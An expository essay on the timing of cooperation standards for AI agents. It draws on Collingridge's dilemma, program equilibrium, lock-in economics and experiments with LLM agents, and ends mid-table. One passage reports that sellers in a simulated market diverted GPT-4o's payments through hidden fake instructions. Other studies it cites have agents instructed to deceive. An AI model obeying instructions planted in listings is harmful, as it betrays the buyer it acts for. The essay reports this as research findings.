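# When to set cooperation standards for AI agents: acting early on little knowledge or late against settled practice

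## The timing problem and what a cooperation standard is

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that acts for a person or an organisation, for example by making bookings and purchases, writing code or negotiating. Many companies build such agents, and agents from different companies increasingly have to deal with one another. A cooperation standard is a shared specification that helps agents from different developers reach and keep outcomes that benefit both sides. It can cover routine details, such as the format of a message, and contentious questions, such as how two agents should split a gain and what one may do when the other breaks an agreement.

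Choosing when to write such a standard is difficult. Early on, a standard is easy to adopt because developers have little to undo, but nobody knows much about how capable agents treat each other. By the time people know more, developers have built products around whatever habits formed in the meantime.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know about them while they can still change the technology. The information problem is that people cannot tell what harm a technology will do while it is young and easy to change. The power problem is that once the technology is in wide use and the harm is plain to see, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

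Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it was easy to change how cars were designed or used, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the ill effects are well known, but other technologies have grown up around the car, and changing one means changing many. Entrenchment is this process by which a practice becomes harder to change as it is used. Collingridge recommended choosing decisions that are easy to correct, though Croy objects that nobody can tell in advance how easy a correction will be.

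Writers on AI policy have adopted the dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. Unlike a law, a cooperation standard is usually voluntary, and it works when enough developers adopt it. The power problem then looks more like a coordination problem among developers, who each gain little by switching unless the others do too, than like a regulator facing a stubborn industry.

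### Why agents from different developers need shared rules

In *The Standard Problem*, Coiera (2023) defines a standard as a common model of interaction that the parties agree on ahead of time. Each party gives up some freedom of choice and expects the benefits of cooperation to make up for it. Agreeing ahead of time creates the timing problem, since the parties settle the model before they meet the tasks they will use it for. Coiera also points out that cooperation does not strictly require a standard, because sufficiently adaptive agents might work out a common model on the spot. This raises the question of why capable, well-meaning agents would need a standard at all.

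A small game gives the answer. Two companies, without consulting each other, have each trained an agent to negotiate. The agents have two draft contracts, B and S, and reach a deal only if both sign the same one. In each cell below, the first number is the first agent's payoff.

| | Second agent signs B | Second agent signs S |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent signs B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent signs S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

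The payoffs come from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021); the contracts are only an illustration. Suppose one developer trained its agent to maximise the total gain. B yields 5 in total and S yields 4, so this agent signs B. The other developer trained its agent to maximise the gain of the worse-off party, who gets 1 under B and 2 under S, so this agent signs S. Both principles are respectable and impartial, but because the agents sign different contracts, both get nothing.

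This failure doesn't depend on the agents being greedy. Suppose the first agent, which would get 4 under B, looks after the worse-off party, while the second maximises the total. Each now signs the draft that is worse for itself, and they still get nothing. A third respectable principle, maximising the product of the two gains, is best met by tossing a fair coin between the drafts. This gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either draft alone. It only works if somebody supplies a coin that both agents can see.

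Stastny and colleagues tested whether the failure occurs in trained agents. They used two learning methods known to produce cooperation and compared pairs that had trained together with pairs that had trained apart. In games with one obvious cooperative outcome, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that had trained apart typically still cooperated. In bargaining games like the one above, their performance fell a little when they pursued the same principle and a great deal when they pursued different ones. In one of these games, where agents collect coins on a grid, an agent punished its partner for moves it mistook for defection, although the partner was following an impartial principle.

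An obvious fix is to make the agents flexible. Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable principles and let it try another when its partner seemed to be following a different one. Coordination then failed only when the two sets had no principle in common. But a flexible agent ends up following the preferred principle of a partner that accepts only one, so every developer has a reason to deploy an inflexible agent. The agents in this study were small learned policies with full knowledge of each other's payoffs, whereas language-model agents can at least talk. Still, the result suggests that even a modest rule could be useful. If every agent had to accept one named principle, alongside any others its developer liked, every pair would have a principle in common.

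### Equilibrium selection and program equilibrium

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. The contract game has two obvious ones, both agents signing B and both signing S, and the theory does not determine which will occur. Equilibrium selection is the problem of arriving at the same one. People often solve it with focal points, options that stand out for reasons unrelated to payoff. Two people who win a prize only by naming the same number from 1 to 100 tend to say 1, 50 or 100, although random picks would match only 1 time in 100. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave similar questions to more than 20 language models and to human participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Models often matched or beat the humans, but humans asked to coordinate did clearly better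 on the Nottingham questions, where the salient answer could depend on culture. Groups of models from one family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups. More reasoning did not help, and one model produced longer and longer rationales and then often defaulted to the first option in a randomly ordered list. Better agents may therefore not solve the selection problem, which is harder when the agents come from different developers.

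Program equilibrium concerns a different obstacle, the lack of trust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) had the players submit computer programs that can read one another. If both submit the same program, which cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, both get 3. A player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to deviate. A program equilibrium is a stable outcome of this kind, among programs whose actions can depend on each other's code. Tennenholtz also proved that a program equilibrium exists for every achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as the others could hold it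 down to, because the programs can punish whoever deviates. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible, but the possible outcomes include lopsided bargains as well as fair ones, so the players still face the problem of equilibrium selection.

### What a standard can fix

A standard for agents can cover four fairly separate layers, and much confusion about timing comes from treating them as one. The lowest layer, message formats, covers how one agent finds another, what a request looks like and how a reply comes back. The second, identity and delegation, covers who an agent is, whom it acts for, what it may do and who can switch it off. These two layers make up the communication protocol. The third, verifiable commitments, covers the technical means by which one agent can check that another is bound to keep its promises. The top layer, conduct rules, sets out how agents should bargain,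 which commitments they should make and how they should respond to defection.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a post giving its author's own opinions. It describes an agent that books a restaurant table through another company's agent. The diner's agent has to discover the other agent, learn what it can do, and hand over credentials without revealing too much about the diner. A human has to approve any payment. These are all matters for the communication protocol. The post then has the two agents "work together to choose a date, a time", without explaining how. If the restaurant wants to fill its empty tables at half past five and the diner wants eight o'clock, the difficulty is how the agents work together, and none of the questions the post lists deals with that.

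Two widely used communication protocols already cover much of the lower level. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. A server offers, say, a calendar or a database in a standard form, and an agent's software can list what is available and call it without custom code for each connection. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 for dealings between agents. An agent publishes a machine-readable card that describes its skills and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it messages, hand it a task, follow the task's progress and collect the result. Neither protocol contains a rule on how an agent should bargain or when it should retaliate, so two agents can exchange A2A messages without error and still both end up with 0 in the contract game.

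Standards for identifying agents are less settled than standards for messaging. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's warning that, without a framework for identifying agents, who set them up and how to turn them off, they "may end up like space junk". Conduct rules also depend on identity, because an agent cannot sensibly retaliate against a defector, or forgive one, if the defector can come back under a new name.

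For commitments, the theory is encouraging up to a point. Tennenholtz's copy-matching program is brittle, since two developers who write it slightly differently get mutual defection. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines four more robust designs. One cooperates with some small probability *ε* and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its move. A defector earns 4*ε* + (1 − *ε*), or 1 + 3*ε*, against this design, which is no better than the 3 from cooperating as long as *ε* is at most 2/3. The other designs look for logical proofs about what the opponent will do. Oesterheld showed that all four cooperate with one another, with one exception. A cautious design called PrudentBot also requires proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector with at least some probability *θ*. If *ε* is 0.05, the copying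 design defects against such a defector with probability 0.95. The pair therefore cooperates if *θ* is 0.9, but if *θ* is 0.99, PrudentBot defects and the copying program cooperates only one time in twenty. A standard could have prevented this failure by specifying *θ*.

Nobody can read a large language model the way these programs read each other, but an agent could submit a short program for the deal at hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models in games of this type, where players can make credible commitments because they can inspect each other's code. It is hard to predict how such programs will interact. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give examples of programs that one would expect to defect against each other but that cooperate. They consider even the outcomes of single games in this setting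 "counterintuitive and poorly understood".

Conduct rules are the least developed layer, partly because people disagree about what the rules should be. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes two agents that both want a fair bargain. One uses the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. An offer that one agent considers fair may look like exploitation to the other. Stastny and colleagues' definition of a norm implies that a complete conduct rule would need three parts, each of which can be wrong independently of the others: the behaviour that complies, a test for departures from it, and a response to them.

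### Fix now or fix later

Suppose developers and standards bodies can either settle a given layer at the end of 2026 or wait until the end of 2028.

Some researchers favor setting standards for communication protocols now. *Position* (2025), a paper on making agents work together across companies' ecosystems, concedes that early standards can slow innovation, but argues that a minimal, extensible foundation avoids most of that harm and guards against closed silos, which market competition alone would not. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (2025) warns that uncoordinated standards can split agents into "protocol islands", but also that low-level standards tend to become hard to change once they are entrenched. Both papers are about connecting agents, and their arguments would need further work before they applied to rules of conduct. A message format can be minimal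 and leave room for later additions, but it is less clear what a minimal rule on retaliation would be.

Whether to set a standard early or late depends on three quantities. The first is how much waiting would teach us that would change the standard's content. The second is the switching cost, which is what it takes to replace a standard or practice already in use. Those who set the wrong rule early face this cost, as do those who waited and must now replace a settled practice. The third is the cost of delay, which includes the benefits lost and harms suffered while no standard exists, plus any increase in the switching cost as other practices take hold. Waiting is better when the expected gain from deciding with more knowledge exceeds the cost of delay.

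These quantities can favor acting early for some rules and waiting for others. In the contract game, a standard naming either principle raises the total payoff from 0 to 4 or 5, so having a rule matters much more than having the better one, and waiting to find out which is better gains little. Agreement may also be easier early on, when developers do not yet know whether their agents will more often have the role that gets 4 or the one that gets 1. By contrast, a rule on punishing defectors could be worse than no rule. If its test for defection repeats the mistake that the coin-collecting agents made, a widely adopted standard would have agents everywhere punishing partners who were trying to be fair.

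## What can be learned about agents before a standard is fixed

Before writing a rule on punishing defectors, a standards body would want to know how often agents mistake a fair partner for a cheat. It can test existing agents to find out. It would also want to know how agents behave in large populations that mix several developers' models, and how stronger agents will behave in a few years. Simulations give some evidence about mixed populations, but they leave out much of what happens in real use. Nobody can test agents that don't exist yet, so the body has to predict their behavior from theory and from trends across past models.

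Several experiments that researchers have run since 2025 would have changed what a standard contains, though usually only a narrow part of it.

### Agents that share a goal

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave 32 language models small mazes to solve. Two agents each saw a copy of the same maze with about half the squares hidden, and they had to combine their copies to get the whole map. They had to agree on every move in a conversation of up to 50 turns, with no set format. For comparison, a single agent got either the full maze or both half-hidden copies. About half the models solved the full maze almost perfectly. Working alone from two half-hidden copies significantly hurt only about a third of them, but nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves.

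Some of the failures were mundane. In one conversation, one copy of Grok 3 gave coordinates with the row first and another copy read them with the column first. Neither noticed, because the start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which look the same either way. OpenAI's o3 did better because it began by stating its coordinate system, its starting point and what it couldn't see. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini explained its symbols but didn't propose a coordinate system. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, o3 and GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When GPT-4.1 mini spoke first, o3 tended to copy its vaguer style.

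This finding would have changed a communication protocol. Requiring each agent to open with a message stating its conventions and what it is missing would take almost no effort. Davidson and colleagues are more sceptical and conclude that nobody can fix a protocol in advance for every situation, or force one on agents that many parties control, so agents must learn to communicate on the fly. But a rule that agents state their conventions doesn't require anyone to foresee the situation.

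o3 does not collaborate well in every setting. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), groups of ten copies of one model worked together for 20 rounds on tasks where agents lost nothing by helping. Groups of o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Across the eight models in the study, general capability barely correlated with performance (0.16), although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. A standards body that had run only this experiment, or only the one in which o3 collaborated well, would have misjudged the model.

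### Agents that trade

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents buy from businesses' agents. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. A purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement, and the customer's gain was the value of the purchase minus its price. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest achievable total gain. When it returned 100 results instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

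The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, though it was about 4.5 times in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. The order of the search results made little difference to the stronger models. A market standard based on experience with human shoppers might well have required marketplaces to shuffle their listings, which would have done little for these models. A more useful rule would have required buyers' agents to collect offers for a fixed time before choosing, but probably nobody would have thought of it without the experiment.

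In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025, each with a budget of $100. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without any preset negotiation protocol. In parallel runs, Anthropic randomly gave some people the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less; the median price was $12. People didn't notice the difference, and rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the fair midpoint. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

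These results count against two plausible rules. Agents evidently don't need a negotiation protocol just to reach a deal, at least when they all come from one developer, which is also when language models coordinate tacitly most easily. A limit on aggressive instructions would have had little effect. The case is stronger for making each side disclose which model represents it, because the losing side can't tell from the outcome which models were used.

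### Agents with a reason to defect

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting self-interested agents to cooperate. Six models played four games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each was told to maximise its own points. Without a mechanism to encourage cooperation, the newer models almost always defected. The study then added one mechanism at a time: repeated games with the same partner, new partners whose records were visible, a mediator who could decide for the agents under a plan everyone knew, or a contract they could sign that attached payments to actions. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

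| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59% |
| Reputation: the partner's own record | 32% |
| Reputation: also the records of the partner's past partners | 23% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

These differences are hard to predict from theory. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller reputation record, mediation and contracts can each sustain full cooperation among rational players, although mechanisms that depend on further rounds work only if those rounds are likely enough. In theory, the fuller record should even work better than a simpler one, because it exposes players who fail to punish defectors. In the experiment it did no better and perhaps worse, though the margins of error overlap. A body that had relied on theory might have put its effort into a detailed reputation format, even though contracts and mediators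 worked much better in the experiment. The experimental results would have changed both the content of a conduct rule and how much priority the body gave to ways of verifying commitments.

Agents that can read each other's programs have another way to cooperate, provided they understand what they read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names and comments were removed, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled. Models did worse on programs that make random choices. The copying program that Oesterheld analysed is robust in theory but relies on chance, so it may be hard for models to predict. A standard for submitted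 programs might reasonably limit randomness, or require a machine-checkable proof instead of relying on a model's reading.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each agent saw its opponent's previous program before rewriting its own. Some agents were instructed to avoid deception, some to deceive when it benefited them, and some only to maximise their payoff. The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate which type would spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In the coin-collecting game, the payoff-maximisers took over. A conduct rule that works in one setting may therefore fail in another, and two games are too few to show in which settings a given rule would work.

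Two follow-up papers from 2026 bear on what a commitment standard should specify. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* works out the equilibria for a fixed library of twelve programs. Both players always cooperate in some of these equilibria, but in another they cooperate with a probability of only 11/18. One fully cooperative equilibrium has both players use DupocBot, a program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. A standard could name that program, and learning this took calculation rather than years of experience with deployed agents. The result depends, however, on which programs are in the library. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in prose and a language model interprets them. If that approach proves reliable, an earlier standard that required executable code would have specified the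 wrong format.

### Large mixed populations

Testing agents in pairs can give a misleading picture of how they behave in large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The models wrote strategies and turned them into code, which played in groups of 4 or 64. Users tended to copy the choices of others who earned more. The table gives total welfare after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

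| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Part of this collapse comes from the payoffs rather than the agents. In the common-fund game, the simulation doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the group. An agent that contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so it has a much stronger incentive to keep the money in the larger group. Many real shared resources have the same structure, such as an online service that slows down when too many agents call it at once.

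The result would matter for any conduct rule built on reciprocity, because an agent in these games saw only how many others had cooperated and couldn't punish a particular defector without hurting everyone. A rule that passed every test in pairs could fail in a crowd, where a standard would need something else, such as visible records or limits on use. Willis and colleagues caution that their agents couldn't talk, had only two actions and followed fixed strategies, and that their users had no brand loyalty or switching costs. They present the results as signs of risk, not forecasts. The mix of models also matters. *Not a Monolith* (2026), which builds on an earlier simulation framework by Willis and others, found that cooperative equilibria differ between labs' models, even among Chinese developers.

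Field evidence is scarcer, and most of it comes from Moltbook, a discussion forum only for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes its agents as running on OpenClaw, open-source software that works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and others. Within three days the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) later reported just over 200,000 agents that humans had verified, with 2 million posts and 15 million comments. Registering took a single request with no proof of identity, so the 1.5 million figure is a poor measure of how many separate agents there were. A standards body would learn more from such data if a standard for identifying agents were already in place.

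*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) used a passively collected archive of the forum. It reports that agents there enforce norms on each other selectively, and presents this as the first large-scale evidence of its kind. The finding is only loosely relevant to conduct rules, because agents on a forum have little to bargain over and an agent gives up almost nothing by posting a disapproving comment. A standards body cannot yet learn from Moltbook how agents from rival companies retaliate when money is at stake.

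### From one generation of models to the next

A standard lasts longer than the models tested before it was set. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models had similar scores for the ability to coordinate, between 0.62 and 0.85, but their cooperation rates in games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. OpenAI's rate fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash.

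The OpenAI figures exaggerate the trend somewhat, because Nano is a smaller class of model than Mini. From one Mini to the next, cooperation still fell sharply, from 50.3% to 6.3%, but the bigger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o Mini. The frontier models also played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination, whereas the cheaper models played each other as well. So the figures don't establish a steady decline at OpenAI, but they do show that a developer's older model doesn't reliably indicate how cooperative its next one will be.

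The experimental set-up can matter as much as the model's generation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both defected in the single-round games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, but cooperated more often than not in Affonso's tests, where most games lasted ten rounds. The models also differed in how much their cooperation depended on the threat of retaliation. In the tenth and last round, when nobody could retaliate any more, Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57% of the time. A conduct rule that relies on the threat of future punishment should therefore leave the last dealing unannounced, or have a third party hold the payment until both sides have delivered.

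Some weaknesses fade in newer models while others persist. In the Microsoft market, businesses could divert GPT-4o's payments by hiding fake instructions in their descriptions, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 largely resisted. But in some conditions Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time, just as GPT-4o did. If a standards body had written rules against both weaknesses in 2024, the first rule would have been less necessary a year later and the second as useful as before. Probably no one could have predicted which rule would become less necessary.

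For agents much stronger than any that exist, findings about incentives are probably a better guide than findings about habits. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned most, the payoff under repeated play, mediation and contracts rose to about 99% or more of the full-cooperation level. Without any mechanism, it fell to 2%. Of the six models tested, the older GPT-4o did worst with a mediator. It sometimes recognised that an action such as delegating was its best choice, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Stronger agents might respond to such mechanisms more reliably. These results are encouraging, but they come from six models in simple games. The theory also allows universal defection, and a much stronger agent might find a contract loophole that no current model would notice.

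### What only use can show

Some behaviour doesn't appear until many people rely on agents, partly because it is rare. Suppose an agent wrongly retaliates once in every 10,000 dealings. A test of 100 dealings has about a 1% chance of catching it, but a market with a million dealings a day would produce about 100 cases. Testers can run more trials, but they have to guess which situations to include.

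People and companies also adapt to agents, which is harder to simulate. The businesses in the Microsoft market did not learn from experience. Real businesses would soon discover that the fastest reply wins, and Bansal and colleagues expect they might then invest in speed at the expense of quality. Nobody has yet had reason to make the decisions that will determine how far this would go, or whether the developers of buyers' agents would correct the bias first. Anthropic similarly warns that companies may learn to design their offers to catch agents' attention, which its employees had little motive to do when selling snowboards to colleagues. A body that wants evidence of how people and companies adapt has to wait until agents are widely used, and by then it faces Collingridge's power problem.

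The other difficulty is that a standard changes the behaviour that standard-setters are trying to observe. Moltbook shows this on a small scale. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), OpenClaw agents that joined the site fetched an instruction file from it every 30 minutes and followed it. The instructions included "be the friend who shows up". During the study, the site added another file with rules on how often agents could post. Counts of friendly comments there therefore partly measure how well agents follow the site's instructions, and counts from before and after the new rules aren't strictly comparable.

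A published conduct rule could have a similar effect through training. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that writing about game strategies in their models' training data may have influenced the programs those models wrote. The rule would presumably enter later models' training data too, and developers would train those models to pass whatever test for defection it contained. An agent might then behave well in the situations the test covers and differently elsewhere. And if nearly every agent follows the rule, nobody can see how agents would have behaved without it. Anyone who later wants to know whether the rule helped will need measurements from before its adoption, covering the same kinds of dealings and agents from several developers.

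## How early practice becomes hard to change

While a standards body gathers evidence, developers keep building agents, and the agents need some way of dealing with one another. Whatever they settle on becomes the practice that a later standard has to displace. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how such practices take hold, mostly by looking at competing technologies. More recently, researchers have watched conventions form and collapse among language-model agents, and the two most widely used agent protocols have now existed long enough for us to see how hard they are to change.

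### Why a population stays put

If a few companies adopt a format for messages between agents, each new user makes it more useful to the others, because there are more agents to communicate with. Economists call this a network effect. The existing users, called the installed base, attract newcomers who want to reach their agents. Other companies then write software for the format, such as code libraries, testing kits and directories of compatible agents. Anyone who prefers a rival format has to do without these tools or rebuild them. Expectations also matter, because a developer choosing a format this year cares who will be using it in three years. If everyone expects a format to win, many developers choose it for that reason, which helps it win.

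These forces can keep a population on a convention that all its members would like to leave. Suppose agents meet at random and use either convention A or convention B. Two agents using A get 3 each, two using B get 2 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. If everyone uses B, an agent that switches to A alone gets 0 instead of 2. Once a share *p* of the population has switched, an agent can expect 3*p* per meeting from using A and 2(1 − *p*) from using B. An agent therefore does better by switching only when *p* is above 40%. If switching also lowers what an agent gets by 0.5 per meeting, the threshold rises to 50%.

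A one-off switching cost matters less to an agent with many dealings. A cost of 50 comes to 0.5 per dealing over 100 dealings but 0.05 over 1,000, which puts the threshold at 41%. The main obstacle for such an agent is the lack of partners.

A large developer can sometimes break the deadlock by accepting a loss at first. Suppose switching is free and a developer whose agents make up 45% of the population moves them all to A. Its agents then get 1.35 per dealing instead of 2. Any other agent would also get 1.35 from A but only 1.10 from B, so the others have a reason to follow, and once they all have, everyone gets 3. A developer with 35% of the agents would lose more, and nobody would follow.

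Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled how a population comes to favour one option. Adopters arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people use it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of developers prefer protocol X by 2 points, half prefer protocol Y by 2 points, and each existing user adds 0.1 points to a protocol's value. Developers arrive in random order and at first choose the protocol they prefer, so the lead shifts back and forth. Once X is more than 20 users ahead, its larger network outweighs the 2-point preference for Y, and every later developer chooses X, including those who prefer Y.

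With these numbers, one protocol or the other locks in after 441 adoptions on average. If each user added only 0.01, a protocol would need a lead of 201 users, and lock-in would take about 40,000 adoptions. The choice stays open much longer when network effects are weak. Arthur concluded that the outcome may be inefficient, that nobody can predict it from ordinary knowledge of supply and demand, and that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily change it. Expectations about what later adopters will choose can make the lock-in worse.

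Arthur's adopters never reconsider their choice, but Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied users who can switch. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), they showed that if all firms prefer a new standard, and all know this, they all move, because whoever goes first can count on the rest to follow. But when firms are unsure how keen the others are, two firms may both prefer the new standard and be willing to follow each other, yet neither is keen enough to go first. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. Talking can eliminate it if the firms want the same thing, but can make it worse if they don't. So a meeting might be enough to move developers to a better message format, which few of them have a reason to oppose, but might do little for a rule on how to split gains.

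In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Farrell and Saloner showed that users can also leave an old standard too soon, a problem called excess momentum. New users who choose a new technology don't count the loss to people on the old one, who end up with fewer partners than they would have had. A company can cause this by announcing a product early, because some users then wait for it instead of joining the existing network. A new version of an agent protocol could strand small developers in the same way if large developers switch and the small ones can't afford to rewrite their software.

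### How often lock-in does harm

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that harmful lock-in is rare. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they accept that people often stay with a choice that has turned out badly because switching would cost more than it is worth. They don't regard this as a market failure, since nobody knew better at the time and nobody would gain by switching now. They call it a market failure only when people stayed with an inferior option although a better one was known and worth the cost of switching, and they found few convincing examples. A sceptical account on the legal reference site FindLaw sets a similarly strict standard. One reason to expect few examples is that somebody can usually profit by ending the problem. If a company owned convention A, it could pay the first agents to switch and recover the money later from users who each gain 1 per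 dealing.

Paul David, whose history of the QWERTY keyboard they had criticized, replied in *Path Dependence, Its Critics and the Quest for 'Historical Economics'* (2001). He argued that hardly any cases would meet the definition, because people tend to fix whatever they can fix at a profit. A loss that is too expensive to undo today is still a loss, and a different choice earlier might have avoided it. David advised policymakers to keep options open for longer than impatient market participants would like.

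On the timing of a standard, David's argument is stronger. Liebowitz and Margolis excuse a bad early choice because the people who made it couldn't have known better. But a standards body deciding in 2026 whether to wait until 2028 can choose how much it will know when it sets the standard, so it has to consider the risk of a mistake that later becomes too expensive to correct. Liebowitz and Margolis's point about profit is also weaker here than in most markets. Nobody can charge for an open protocol as the owner of a patented technology can, and it is hard to see how anybody could own a rule about forgiving defectors, so fewer parties have a reason to pay the first adopters.

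### Conventions among language-model agents

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language-model agents form conventions without being told to. In most of their runs, 24 agents running the same model met in random pairs, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions but was not told it belonged to a population. With three of the four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole population was using one letter by round 15 (the length of a round scales with the number of agents). Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents reached agreement at a comparable speed.

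The populations favoured some letters even when the individual agents didn't. With no history, a Llama 3.1 agent choosing between Q and M picked each about half the time. But it reacted differently to equivalent histories. After a round in which it played M and its partner played Q, then a round with the reverse, it chose M 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this accumulated over many interactions until M was clearly the more likely convention, a bias that testing one agent at a time would have missed.

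In larger populations, chance matters even less. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how four models choose between two words after every possible recent history, and used the records to simulate populations too large to run directly. Above a certain size, every population of a given model that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The favoured word also differed between models. For example, when the choice was between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", and populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

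In Arthur's account, by contrast, the order of arrival decides the winner. If large populations of agents behave as these simulations suggest, a standards body could predict which convention would emerge without a standard. It would also have less reason to hope that the population would reach a good one by chance.

Real populations mix several models. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave each model in a mixed population its own meaningless starting label and waited for the population to agree on one. In all seven model families they tested, the most capable model's label won most often. When half the agents ran a larger model and half a smaller one from the same family, the larger model's label won 67% to 83% of the time. The labels of three similarly sized models from different families won about equally often. The developer of the strongest widely used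 model may therefore unintentionally have an outsized influence on early practice.

Once a population has a convention, a minority can still overturn it. To measure how large the minority must be, researchers add agents that always use a different word from the convention, whatever the others do. Two 2026 studies extended the work of Flint Ashery and colleagues. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran a similar game on twelve open-weight models. Ten formed conventions, and the study tested whether a minority could overturn them in nine of those ten. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations in which agents deal only with certain others, and a few agents, called hubs, deal with many.

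| Population | Committed minority needed to overturn the convention |
|---|---|
| Humans in laboratory experiments | about 25% |
| 24 or 48 agents, four models (Flint Ashery and colleagues) | 2% to 67% |
| 24 agents, nine open-weight models (Bin Tareaf) | 20% for two models, 30–40% for five, not reached at 40% for two |
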